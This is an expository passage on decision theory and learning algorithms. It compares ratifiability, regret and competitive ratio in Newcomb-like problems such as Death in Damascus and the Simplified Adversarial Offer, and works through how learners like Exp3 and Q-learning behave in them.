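As long as the expected reward is positive, the competitive ratio is 1 for exactly the same policies, so a policy passes all three tests or none. Because regret is an average shortfall, it also measures how far a policy is from being ratifiable. At p = 1/2 in the appendix's problem, half of the agent's choices fall short by 1/8, so its regret is 1/16.

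The two criteria could still differ if the lowest achievable regret were above zero, because no policy would then be ratifiable and an agent that minimises regret would choose a policy that ratificationism forbids. Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous problem, meaning one in which a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the payoffs, has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The lowest possible regret in these problems is therefore zero, and the policies that minimise regret are exactly the ratifiable ones. If expected rewards are positive, the policies that minimise the competitive ratio are also exactly the ratifiable ones.

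With two actions, the theorem follows from how the difference D(a1) − D(a2) changes as p goes from 0 to 1. If a1 is no better than a2 at p = 0, then always choosing a2 is ratifiable. If a1 is at least as good as a2 at p = 1, then always choosing a1 is ratifiable. Otherwise, a1 is better when the agent never takes it and worse when the agent always does, so the difference goes from positive to negative. Since it changes continuously, it must equal zero at some p in between, where the two actions are equally good and the mixture is therefore ratifiable. For more than two actions, Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which plays the same role in more dimensions.

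Skyrms's "Mean Demon" illustrates the remaining possibility. The demon predicts whether the agent will choose a1 or a2. If he is right, the agent loses 50 for a1 or 100 for a2, and if he is wrong, it loses nothing. Neither action is ratifiable, since deciding on either makes the other look better. Suppose the agent can randomise, choosing a1 with probability p, and the demon can predict its choice only by running a copy of its program, which randomises independently. Then the expected payoff is −50p for a1 and −100(1 − p) for a2. Both are about −33 at p = 2/3, so this mixture is ratifiable. Skyrms warns against relying on such a solution, because randomising might be costly or the demon might be able to predict the outcome.

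Continuity is essential too. Suppose a predictor can read p exactly. He pays 1 for a1 if p is below 1/2 and nothing for it otherwise, while a2 always pays 1/2. Below 1/2, a1 is the better action, so a ratifiable policy would have to take it every time, but then p would be 1. From 1/2 upwards, a2 is better, and a ratifiable policy would have to have p = 0. No policy is ratifiable, and the three criteria come apart:

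- Ratificationism rejects every policy.
- Regret is lowest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4 and the agent earns 1/4.
- The competitive ratio falls towards 4/3 as p approaches 1/2 from below, and the expected reward rises towards 3/4. At p = 1/2 itself the ratio jumps to 2, so no policy has the lowest ratio.

A predictor who estimates p by sampling cannot produce such a jump, because near 1/2 his estimate will sometimes fall on the wrong side.

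### A charge for being predictable

One might suspect that ratifiability gives up reward only in problems that closely resemble Newcomb's, where people already disagree about the right choice. Bell and colleagues give an example with a different structure, in which the best policy is to randomise. Its payoffs are

D(a1) = 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²

D(a2) = −100(p − 1/2)²

One can think of the squared term as a penalty for being predictable. The penalty is 0 for an agent that flips a fair coin and 25 for one that always takes the same action. The agent incurs the penalty whichever action it takes, and a1 adds 1 to its reward.

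The expected reward is p − 100(p − 1/2)², since the agent collects the extra 1 with probability p and the charge always applies. Its derivative, 1 − 200(p − 1/2), is zero at p = 0.505, so the best policy takes a1 slightly more than half the time. This policy earns 0.505 minus a charge of 0.0025, or 0.5025.

Under every policy, a1 gives 1 more reward than a2. Any policy that ever takes a2 therefore fails the strong test, so the only ratifiable policy is p = 1, which has an expected reward of 1 − 25 = −24. Moving from the best policy to the ratifiable one raises the agent's chance of getting the extra 1 from 0.505 to 1, but increases the penalty by almost 25.

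The weak version of ratifiability allows the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but it rules out the best policy here, because that policy takes two actions with different payoffs. The only policies it allows here are to take a1 every time, for −24, or a2 every time, for −25.

Regret in this problem is 1 − p, the probability of missing the extra reward of 1. It never exceeds 1, while expected rewards range from −25 to just over 0.5. The policy with the highest expected reward still has a regret of 0.495.

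The competitive ratio can be misleading here because some rewards are negative. At p = 0, the better action gets a reward of −24 and the policy gets −25. This gives a ratio of 0.96, which is below the perfect score of 1 even though the policy does worse than the better action. Adding 30 to every reward makes them all positive. The ratio is then 1.2 at p = 0, about 1.016 at the best policy and 1 at p = 1, so minimising it again selects the ratifiable policy. Adding 30 does not change regret or ratifiability, because both depend only on differences between rewards under the same policy.

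### Cigars, cigarettes or neither

Philosophers have other reasons to doubt ratificationism. In some problems, an agent who can't randomise has no ratifiable option, yet some choice still seems reasonable. In 2007, Andy Egan considered a version that allows for this, called lexical ratificationism. Under this version, the agent prefers any ratifiable option to any unratifiable one. If several options are ratifiable, or none is, the agent chooses among them by evidential value, which is how good the outcome would probably be given that the agent chose the option.

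Egan rejected this view too, because of a case he credited to Anil Gupta. A man is deciding whether to smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke at all. People who choose cigars tend to have a medical condition that makes cigarettes best for them and not smoking worst. People who choose cigarettes tend to have a condition that makes cigars best for them and not smoking worst. People who don't smoke tend to be best off not smoking.

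This description doesn't specify any payoffs. The ones below fit it, and they also make the typical non-smoker badly off.

| Condition typical of | Cigars | Cigarettes | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigar smokers | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Cigarette smokers | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Non-smokers | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose for simplicity that the correlation is perfect. If the man decides on cigars, he learns that cigarettes would be better for him, and if he decides on cigarettes, he learns the same about cigars, so neither decision is ratifiable. If he decides not to smoke, he learns that this was the right choice, so that decision is ratifiable. Under lexical ratificationism, he should therefore not smoke, for a payoff of 1, although either kind of smoking would have given him 6. The two better options are ruled out because, whichever he chose, the other would have been slightly better. An agent that minimises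 regret would also choose not to smoke, since not smoking has a regret of 0 and each kind of smoking has a regret of 2.

Not smoking can seem irrational even without these particular numbers. A man who is torn between cigars and cigarettes has good reason to think he has one of the two smokers' conditions, and with either one, not smoking is his worst option. Egan thought the case refuted every form of ratificationism.

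The case depends on the man being unable to randomise. If he could choose between cigars and cigarettes by flipping a fair coin, and if his condition depended on this policy as the opaque box's contents depend on a program's policy, each kind of smoking would give a reward of 7 and not smoking would give 0. The coin flip would be ratifiable and would have a higher expected reward than any other policy. But a medical condition presumably doesn't depend on a coin flip, so randomising doesn't help the man in Egan's story. Even if it did, requiring ratifiability wouldn't be enough to make him flip the coin, because not smoking would also be ratifiable. He would need a further rule, such as choosing the ratifiable policy with the highest reward.

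In 2011, Johan Gustafsson defended a new version of ratificationism that, he argues, gives the right recommendation in this case and in two others that Egan had used against causal and evidential decision theory. Not smoking is the only one of the three options that passes Jeffrey's test, so a version that recommends smoking must use a different test. So even if Gustafsson's defence succeeds, it does not justify the requirement that led to the lower reward in the appendix's problem.

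It is easy to weaken the ratifiability requirement so much that it no longer affects the agent's choice. For example, one could also admit any option whose reward, given that the agent chooses it, is at least as high as the reward of each ratifiable option, given that the agent chooses that one. Both kinds of smoking would then qualify, with a reward of 6 against 1. So would a1 in the appendix's problem, with 3/4 against 1/4. But the option with the highest reward always qualifies, so an agent that chooses the admitted option with the highest reward would make the same choice without considering ratifiability.

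### A requirement or one consideration among several

All these losses come from treating ratifiability as a strict requirement that no amount of reward can outweigh. Bell and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about whether ratifiability is a principle of rationality. Skyrms allows that an agent who recognises that a problem has no ratifiable option "may as well forget about ratifiability" and take the action with the highest current expected utility, even though it foresees regretting it.

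Skyrms also proves a result suggesting that ratifiability is more a by-product of self-knowledge than a rule. Suppose an agent knows that she will receive some information and then choose the action with the best expected causal effects, and also knows which action she will choose for each thing she might learn. Then she can be sure in advance that she will choose a ratifiable action. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must already be certain that she will take both boxes, and for her, ratifiability adds nothing to causal decision theory. The result gives someone who is willing to take one box no reason to accept ratifiability, because they do not satisfy its assumptions.

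An agent could instead treat ratifiability as one consideration among several. At the least, it could use it to break ties between policies that earn the same, which would never cost it anything. It could also give ratifiability some weight against reward. Since regret measures how far a policy is from being ratifiable, suppose that the agent maximises its expected reward minus w times its regret. In the appendix's problem, this quantity is

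V(p) − w × regret = 1/4 + 3p/4 − (1 + w)p²/4

For any weight w up to 1/2, the agent still chooses a1 with certainty. Above that, the best probability p of choosing a1 is 3 / (2 + 2w), which is 1/2 when w = 2 and 1/10 when w = 14. It never reaches zero, however large w is. Only an agent that gives regret absolute priority would choose a2 every time and earn the minimum reward.

In the dollar version of Newcomb's problem, each increase in p raises the reward 999 times as much as it raises the regret, so the agent switches from always taking one box to always taking both when w rises above 999.

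## When do these criteria agree with reward, and when do they not?

In many problems, avoiding regret costs the agent nothing. Whether it does depends on how the expected reward changes with p. Since V(p) = p × D(a1) + (1 − p) × D(a2), a small rise in p changes the reward in two ways. The agent takes a1 more often and a2 less often, and the payoffs themselves move because the predictor responds to the new policy. The product rule of calculus separates the two:

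V′(p) = [D(a1) − D(a2)] + [p × D′(a1) + (1 − p) × D′(a2)]

Here D′(a) is the rate at which the payoff of action a changes as p rises. The first bracket is the *payoff gap* between the actions, and the second is the *policy effect*.

With two actions, regret is the size of the payoff gap multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse action. Regret does not depend on the policy effect, so neither does ratifiability, because the ratifiable policies are those with zero regret. The slope of the expected reward includes both the payoff gap and the policy effect. The following table gives their values at the best policy in four of the earlier problems.

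| Problem | Best policy | Payoff gap | Policy effect | Is the best policy ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The appendix's problem | p = 1 | −1/4 | 1/2 | No |
| The same problem with a1 penalised | p = 0 | 0 | −1/4 | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem in dollars | p = 1 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | No |
| The charge for being predictable | p = 0.505 | 1 | −1 | No |

In an ordinary decision problem, the payoffs don't depend on p, so the policy effect is zero and the slope equals the payoff gap. The policies with no regret are then exactly those with the highest expected reward.

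When the policy effect isn't zero, the best policy may still be ratifiable. If the best policy is to take a1 every time, it is ratifiable as long as a1 gives at least as much reward as a2 at p = 1. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box gives less than taking both at p = 1, and always taking one box is best only because the policy effect outweighs this gap. If the best policy mixes the two actions, the slope there is zero, so the gap and the policy effect must cancel, and the mixture is ratifiable only if both are zero.

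### An agent that might be the copy

The policy effect has a concrete meaning when the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Suppose the copy has the same experiences as the original, so the agent can't tell which it is, and the agent cares only about what the original receives. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study this situation in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* ("CDT" is causal decision theory). In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist who thinks each possibility equally likely should take one box. If she is the copy, doing so puts the million in the box, and if she is the original, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth $499,500 more on average than two-boxing.

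The same reasoning works in the appendix's problem. If the agent is the original, choosing a1 instead of a2 loses p/4, which is the payoff gap. If it is the copy, choosing a1 adds 1/2 to the original's reward, and another 1/4 if the original takes a2, for an average of 1/2 + (1 − p)/4, which is the policy effect. An agent that gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 therefore values a1 more than a2 by half the slope of V. This slope is positive at every p, so the agent always prefers a1.

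Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for every problem in which the predictions vary smoothly with the policy. In these problems, a causal theorist can assign probabilities to being somebody's model of herself that make the best policy ratifiable. The result depends entirely on these unusual beliefs. A causal theorist who is certain that she is the original can consider only the payoff gap.

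### How much can ratifiability cost?

If the payoffs respond only weakly to the policy, a ratifiable policy can't be much worse than the best one. Suppose that no action's payoff changes faster than k per unit of p. Let r be a ratifiable policy and p* the best policy. At r, no action pays more than V(r). Moving from r to p* raises each payoff by at most k × |p* − r|, so at p* no action pays more than V(r) + k × |p* − r|. Since V(p*) is an average of those payoffs,

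V(p*) − V(r) ≤ k × |p* − r|

In Newcomb's problem, k is $1,000,000, and a ratifiable policy earns $999,000 less than the best policy, which is nearly the maximum loss. But Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomb-like. If a self-driving car's policy could never shift the payoff of either driving style by more than 2 points out of 100, a ratifiable policy would be at most 2 points worse than the best one.

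Machine learning researchers have studied a closely related question under the name *performative prediction*, where deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. For example, an election forecast can affect turnout. A model is *stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that its deployment produces, and *optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss if it were deployed instead. Stability is the counterpart of ratifiability, with models in place of policies. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), stability and optimality coincide when the data don't depend on which model is deployed, but in general neither property implies the other.

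*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case in which the only stable model is the worst one. In a simple version, a model is a number θ between −1 and 1, deploying it sets every data point to z = 3θ/4, and its loss is θ²/2 − θz. For fixed data, the loss is lowest when θ = z, so a stable model must satisfy θ = 3θ/4, which means θ = 0. When the model's effect on the data is included, the loss is −θ²/4. This is 0 for the stable model and lower for every other, falling to −1/4 at θ = ±1. A developer who keeps retraining the model on the latest data multiplies θ by 3/4 each time, and so approaches the model with the highest loss.

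An earlier theorem guarantees that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model. Miller and colleagues point out that this guarantee is often too loose to be useful. In this example, it implies that the stable and optimal models are within 1.5 of each other, but every model is within 1 of the stable one.

Looking for stability still has a practical advantage. Data collected under one model generally can't be used to determine how a different model would perform after deployment, so optimality is harder to certify than stability. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work that uses stability as a proxy for optimality, partly because stability is easier to check and the main algorithms only have to retrain. Similarly, an agent in a Newcomb-like problem can check whether its policy is ratifiable by occasionally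 trying each action, but to find the best policy it must know what the payoffs would be under policies it doesn't follow.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a problem in which ratifiability gives the best result. Death is coming for you tomorrow, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He has already chosen his city by predicting yours, and you will die if you are in the same one. Bell and colleagues let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and they assume that Death goes to each city with the probability that you do. If p is the probability of staying, then

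D(stay) = 10(1 − p)

D(flee) = 10p

V(p) = 20p(1 − p)

Always staying and always fleeing both earn 0. Tossing a fair coin earns 5, more than any other policy. It is also the only ratifiable policy, because the two cities are equally safe only at p = 1/2.

The payoff gap and the policy effect are both 10 − 20p here, because the reward depends only on whether you and Death choose different cities. Making you slightly likelier to stay changes the chance of a mismatch by as much as making Death slightly likelier to go to Damascus. The slope of V is therefore twice the payoff gap. Both are zero at the best policy, so the gap gives you no reason to do anything else.

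*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a general theorem that covers this case. Suppose the members of a team have interchangeable roles, receive the same payoff and follow the same policy. If no small change to the shared policy would improve the payoff, no member could do better by departing from it alone. The agent and the predictor's copy form such a team if swapping their actions never changes the reward, so the best policy is then ratifiable. In one of the paper's examples, two self-driving taxis must each decide whether to serve a group going home or a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. Their best shared policy is for each to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average, and neither taxi could do better by changing its policy alone.

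Newcomb's problem lacks this symmetry. If the agent takes two boxes and its copy takes one, the agent receives $1,001,000, but if they swap actions it receives nothing.

A small departure from symmetry lowers reward only slightly. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) discusses a traveller called Carl, for whom fleeing to Aleppo costs the equivalent of $1,000. Under James Joyce's ratification procedure, Carl ends up assigning a probability of 50.05% to staying in Damascus. Suppose that he chooses with this probability, that survival is worth $1,000,000 to him, and that Death again bases its prediction only on an independent copy of him. The best policy is then to stay with probability 50.025%, and Carl's ratifiable policy yields about 12.5 cents less on average.

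All these figures assume that Death can't foresee the toss. If he predicts the action itself without error, every policy earns zero, minus the cost of any travel. *Functional Decision Theory* therefore distinguishes being undecided from having a truly random coin, which would give Carl a 50% chance of escaping.

Reward and ratifiability can also agree when the other party is hostile. Bell and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and plays a best response to it, a policy can be ratifiable only if it secures the highest payoff the agent can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each move a third of the time.

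### Zero regret with a poor result

Even when the best policy is ratifiable, worse policies may be ratifiable too. In Bell and colleagues' coordination game, the agent faces an opponent who draws his action from the same policy. The agent receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they choose differently. If p is the probability of choosing a, then D(a) = 2p and D(b) = 1 − p, so three policies are ratifiable.

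| p | D(a) | D(b) | V(p), expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three have zero regret, and the mixture earns less than any other policy. As in Death in Damascus, the slope of V is twice the payoff gap. Both are zero at p = 1/3, but here that point is the minimum of V instead of the maximum.

The mixture is unstable. If p is slightly above 1/3, a gives a higher reward than b, and if p is slightly below 1/3, b gives a higher reward, so an agent that adjusted its policy would tend to move away from the mixture. Always choosing b is much more stable. An agent that does this sees a reward of 1 for b and 0 for a, so it has no reason to change, although it would receive twice as much reward by always choosing a.

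Taking the policy effect into account wouldn't remove every bad policy either. Under the beliefs that Cooper and colleagues propose, a policy is ratifiable whenever the slope of the expected reward towards each action is zero or negative. On a smooth curve, the slope is zero at the bottom as well as at the top. In their variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, cooperating with probability 0.88 is best and cooperating with probability 0.36 is worst, yet both policies are ratifiable under these beliefs.

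As with the cigars and cigarettes, avoiding these outcomes takes a further rule that compares the ratifiable policies by reward.

In the next example, regret gives no guidance at all. Oesterheld and colleagues change their version of Newcomb's problem so that a2 no longer carries a bonus:

D(a1) = D(a2) = 1/4 + p/2

The payoff gap is zero at every p, so every policy has zero regret and a competitive ratio of 1, and is arguably ratifiable. Yet the policy effect is always 1/2, and the expected reward rises from 1/4 at p = 0 to 3/4 at p = 1. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that any learner would be Hannan consistent here, including one that always earned the minimum.

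This is Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box, so the usual argument for taking both boxes doesn't apply. A causal decision theorist is indifferent between the actions and could break the tie in favour of a1. But if a2 gave even slightly more reward than a1 under either prediction, the only policy without regret would be the one with the lowest reward.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

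Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Action a0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action a1 gives a reward of 1 if the agent's own program, run on the same problem, chooses a0, and 0 otherwise.

If an agent can't randomise and takes a0, it gets a reward of 1/2, but a1 would have given it 1. If it takes a1, it gets 0, but a0 would have given it 1/2. Its regret is 1/2 in both cases, so regret gives it no reason to prefer a reward of 1/2 to a reward of 0. Neither action is ratifiable. The competitive ratio is 2 for a0 and infinite for a1, so it distinguishes the two actions.

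Over many rounds, minimising regret would lower this agent's reward. Always choosing a0 earns 1/2 per round, but a1 would have earned 1 each time, so the average regret is 1/2. If the agent instead alternates between the two actions, its average reward is only 1/4. Taking either action in every round, with the predictions held fixed, would have earned an average of 1/2, so the average regret is 1/4. No other division of the rounds gives less regret, so the agent can't be Hannan consistent.

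If the agent can randomise and the predictor can't see its random draw, a1 gives an average reward of 1 − p, where p is the probability of choosing a1.

| p | D(a0) | D(a1) | V(p), expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The expected reward is (1 − p)(1/2 + p), which is highest at p = 1/4. There, the payoff gap in favour of a1 is 1/4, but the policy effect is −1/4, because choosing a1 more often lowers its reward. An agent that responds only to the gap keeps increasing p until a1 is no better than a0, which happens at p = 1/2. It then has no regret, but its expected reward is the same as if it always took the safe action.

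The simplified problem is based on an "adversarial offer" that Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021. A buyer may pay $1 for one of two boxes, or decline. The seller has put $3 in each box that he predicted the buyer would not buy. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) observes that randomising would solve the buyer's dilemma, which is why the original problem has to forbid it. If the seller can't foresee the random draw, buying each box half the time is ratifiable and makes an average profit of $0.50. But the buyer could make more with a policy that isn't ratifiable, which is to buy each box a third of the time and decline otherwise. Each purchase would then make an average profit of $1, so the overall average, including the times the buyer declines, would be $0.67.

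### An action that pays only while it is rare

Oesterheld and colleagues note that if an agent can get a high reward by taking some action with a small probability, then minimising regret will lead it to take that action with high probability in a fixed share of rounds. For example, suppose action x gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes it with probability at most 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while action y always gives 1/2. The best policy takes x with probability 0.1 and has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55. If the agent takes x with a higher probability, it gets a reward only when it takes y, so its expected reward is less than 0.45.

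An agent that follows the best policy in every round always has large regret. If it had taken x every time, with the predictions held fixed, it would have received a reward of 1 per round, which is 0.45 more than it actually receives.

To see what an agent must do to make its average regret vanish, let f be the share of rounds in which it keeps x at or below the threshold. With the predictions held fixed, x would have averaged f and y would have averaged 1/2. The agent itself averages at most 0.55 in the rounds below the threshold and 0.45 in the others, or 0.45 + 0.1f overall. In the long run this has to match both alternatives:

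0.45 + 0.1f ≥ 1/2, so f must be at least 1/2

0.45 + 0.1f ≥ f, so f can be at most 1/2

The agent must therefore exceed the threshold in half of all rounds, and it averages 0.50 instead of 0.55. This removes its regret about x by making x worthless half the time. The "high probability" need only be above the threshold, so the agent could alternate between a probability of 0.1 and one very slightly higher.

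The loss is small with these numbers, but it can be larger. If the threshold is 1/2 and the reward for y is only 0.1, the best policy again earns 0.55. The same calculation shows that an agent with vanishing regret must exceed the threshold in nine rounds out of ten and averages 0.10. In both versions, it earns the same as it would by always taking y.

The formula for the slope does not show this, because the payoffs are constant on either side of the threshold. The policy effect is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. If the payoff of x instead fell steeply but continuously from 1 to 0 just above p = 0.1, it would equal 1/2 at some point. The mixture at that point would be the only ratifiable policy, and it too would earn 1/2.

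When predictions can change abruptly with the policy, unusual beliefs about who one might be can't always make the best policy ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove this for any theory of such beliefs that meets two modest conditions: an agent with an exact copy must give some probability to being that copy, and an agent must give none to being in a situation that can't occur.

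## Do learning algorithms end up with the lower reward?

So far the agent has known exactly how its payoffs depend on p, but a learning algorithm usually lacks this information. It chooses an action, receives a reward, adjusts its policy and chooses again, often many thousands of times. Researchers commonly judge such algorithms by their regret, and in the appendix's problem any algorithm that achieves low regret ends up earning close to the minimum. Results vary more for algorithms that instead estimate the value of each action. Some cannot ever settle on the best policy but still earn almost as much as if they had.

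### Why low regret is a standard goal

In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among several slot machines and sees only the reward of the machine he plays. The classical version assumes that each machine pays out at random from a fixed distribution. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) drops this assumption and lets an adversary set the rewards however he likes. Its example is a sender who repeatedly chooses a route for data through a network and learns only how well that route performed. The paper allows for an adversary because the routes' performance may change in ways that no simple statistical model describes.

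Against such an adversary, no learner can keep up with the best series of choices, so learners are usually compared with the single action that does best over the whole run. Hannan consistency, which James Hannan and David Blackwell first investigated, requires that the learner's average regret per round relative to this action go to zero with probability 1.

This guarantee is attractive when the rewards don't depend on the learner. If one slot machine is better than the rest, a Hannan consistent gambler will in the long run earn as much per round as someone who had played it from the start. The guarantee is also useful against an opponent. Auer and colleagues show that a player with low regret in a repeated zero-sum game, even without knowing the payoffs, will earn on average at least what the best randomised strategy could have guaranteed.

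### How Exp3 keeps its regret low

The simplest algorithm in their paper is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It keeps a weight, initially 1, for each of its K actions, and has one setting, γ, between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps.

1. Give each action a probability of (1 − γ) times its share of the total weight, plus γ/K. The second part makes sure that the algorithm keeps trying every action.
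2. Draw an action with these probabilities and receive its reward.
3. Estimate the reward of every action. For the action drawn, the estimate is the reward divided by the probability of drawing it. For every other action it is 0.
4. Multiply each action's weight by e raised to the power of γ/K times its estimate.

Suppose Exp3 plays the appendix's problem with γ = 0.1. In the first round p is 1/2. If the algorithm draws a2 and the predictor's copy draws a1, the reward is 1, so the estimate for a2 is 1 divided by 1/2, which is 2. The weight of a2 rises to about 1.105, and p falls to about 0.478 for the next round.

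The division in the third step makes up for the rewards the algorithm doesn't observe. If Exp3 takes an action with probability 1/10 and the action would give a reward of 0.6, its estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. Each action's estimate therefore equals, on average, the reward the action would have given in that round.

This only works if the reward doesn't depend on the draw. An adversary who foresees each draw between two actions could give a reward of 0 for the action drawn and 1 for the other. Exp3 would then receive only zeros, so its weights would never change. One of the two actions would have had a reward of 1 in at least half of the rounds, so the average regret would be at least 1/2. Anyone who has a deterministic learner's code can do the same to it, as the Simplified Adversarial Offer showed.

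The predictor in the appendix's problem has a copy of the algorithm with the same weights, and so the same p, but the copy makes its own draw, so he doesn't know the algorithm's present draw. Auer and colleagues allow for an adversary who knows the algorithm and all its past draws but not the present one, although they leave to the reader the "easy but lengthy" check that their results still hold.

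If the number of rounds T is known in advance and γ is set accordingly, Exp3's expected total regret is at most 2.63 × √(T × K × ln K). With two actions, this is about 3.1 × √T, or 3.1/√T per round. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly with T, because for any algorithm there are rewards for which its total regret is at least √(KT)/20 (once T is at least K). Exp3's regret can vary a lot from run to run, so Auer and colleagues also give a more cautious variant, which restarts with a doubled horizon whenever it runs out of rounds, and prove that it is Hannan consistent.

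Exp4 extends the method to a pool of "experts", each of which recommends probabilities for the actions in every round. Exp4 assigns the weights to these experts. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Exp4 because, in their own theory, they also judge a learner against a set of hypotheses about how to choose.

Adding an expert who always recommends a1 to Exp4's pool would not make Exp4 do well in Newcomb-like problems. Exp4 scores each expert by the reward the recommended action would have earned in the current round, given the current prediction. When p is close to 0, this expert scores about 1/4, although an agent that followed the expert in every round would earn 3/4.

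### What low regret does to the reward

In the appendix's problem, a2 is the best action in every round, whatever the learner's policy. A round in which the learner chooses a1 with probability p adds p²/4 to the regret. If the average regret per round is e, the average of p² is 4e. The average of a set of numbers can't exceed the square root of the average of their squares, so the average of p is at most 2√e.

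The expected reward in each round is 1/4 + 3p/4 − p²/4. Averaging over the rounds gives

Average reward = 1/4 + (3/4) × (average of p) − e ≤ 1/4 + (3/2)√e

The last column below shows how many rounds Exp3 needs for its guarantee to ensure an average regret of at most e, when it is tuned for that number of rounds.

| Average regret e | Average of p is at most | Average reward is at most | Rounds for Exp3 |
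|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 96,000 |
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.5 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.265 | 960 million |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | – |

A learner with an average regret of 0.01 earns at most 0.40 per round here, when it could have had 0.75, although that regret would look like a success in most bandit problems. (Keeping the −e term that the inequality omits would lower the 0.40 to 0.39.) As the regret approaches zero, the reward falls to 0.25. The bound depends only on the regret, so it applies to every Hannan consistent learner.

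The regret guarantee can take a long time to have any effect, though. Exp3 needs rewards between 0 and 1, so the rewards in the dollar version of Newcomb's problem have to be divided by $1,001,000. A constant one-boxer's regret is then about 0.001 per round, and Exp3's guarantee doesn't fall below this until about 9.6 million rounds. A learner could therefore one-box almost every time in a million-round test without violating the guarantee.

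Similarly, according to Oesterheld and colleagues, two regret learners playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other necessarily converge to defecting. So do players who best respond to the frequencies of their opponent's past moves.

### Learners that estimate the value of each action

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the reward from each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate, called a Q-value, rather than aiming at low regret. When there is only one situation to learn about, an action's Q-value can be the average of the rewards it has brought so far.

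Bell and colleagues prove that if the policy of such a learner converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions that pay the most given that policy. Their theorem has two conditions:

- The learner is *greedy in the limit*. The probability that it takes an action whose estimate is clearly below the highest one goes to zero.
- Its estimates are *accurate in the limit*. If the policy converges, the estimates converge to what the actions really pay under the policy it converges to.

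To see why the conditions are enough, suppose that a learner in the appendix's problem converged to p = 1/2. Under that policy, a1 gives a reward of 0.5 and a2 gives 0.625. The second condition implies that the learner's estimates would eventually reflect most of this difference. The first implies that the learner would then take a1 less and less, so p would go to 0 instead of 1/2. The same argument rules out every limit above 0, because a2 always gives p/4 more reward than a1. The learner can therefore converge only to p = 0, which gives a reward of 0.25.

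The second condition is easy to meet in a continuous problem. Bell and colleagues show that the estimates are accurate under three standard update rules (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA), as long as the learner stores a separate estimate for each action, tries every action infinitely often and gradually gives less weight to new rewards. They expect most well-designed learners to meet the condition.

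A learner that stops exploring may not end up with the lower reward. If it tries a2 only a few times, its estimate for a2 can stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues have a second theorem for this case, which requires accurate estimates only for the actions that the learner takes infinitely often. The limit policy then only has to be weakly ratifiable. Every policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, so the learner might settle on a1 and earn 0.75 or on a2 and earn 0.25.

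Stopping early doesn't always let a learner reach the best policy. In the problem with a charge for being predictable, the best policy isn't even weakly ratifiable, so no learner that meets the conditions of either theorem can converge to it.

### Learners that never settle

Both theorems apply only if the policy converges. Whether it does depends partly on how the learner explores, and Bell and colleagues consider two common methods. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise. A *softmax* learner takes every action with a probability that rises with its estimate, and a "temperature" controls how steeply. The temperature starts high, so the learner chooses almost evenly, and then falls until the learner nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

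An ε-greedy learner cannot converge in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin and this learner always strongly prefers one city. When it switches to the other city, Death switches too. With ε = 0.01, the learner and Death each go to the learner's preferred city with probability 0.99, so the learner's expected reward is 20 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.2, compared with 5 for tossing a fair coin.

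The same kind of learner can do far better in the appendix's problem. Suppose again that ε = 0.01, that the estimates are plain averages, and that the learner has been choosing a1 for a while. With p = 0.99, a1 gives an average reward of 0.745, and the occasional trials of a2 give 0.9925. These trials raise the estimate for a2 until it overtakes the estimate for a1, and the learner switches. This changes p to 0.01, where a2 gives only 0.2575, so the estimate for a2 soon falls. The estimate for a1 stays at about 0.745 because the learner now rarely takes a1, so the learner switches back once the estimate for a2 drops below that.

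One round of preferring a2 lowers a2's average by about as much as two trials raise it. In 10,000 rounds, the learner therefore takes a2 about 100 times as a trial and another 50 times because a2 looks best. Its average reward is about 0.745, close to the maximum of 0.75, and its average regret is about 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. If ε slowly went to zero, the share of rounds in which the learner takes a1 could approach 1, but its policy still wouldn't converge because it would keep switching, though less and less often.

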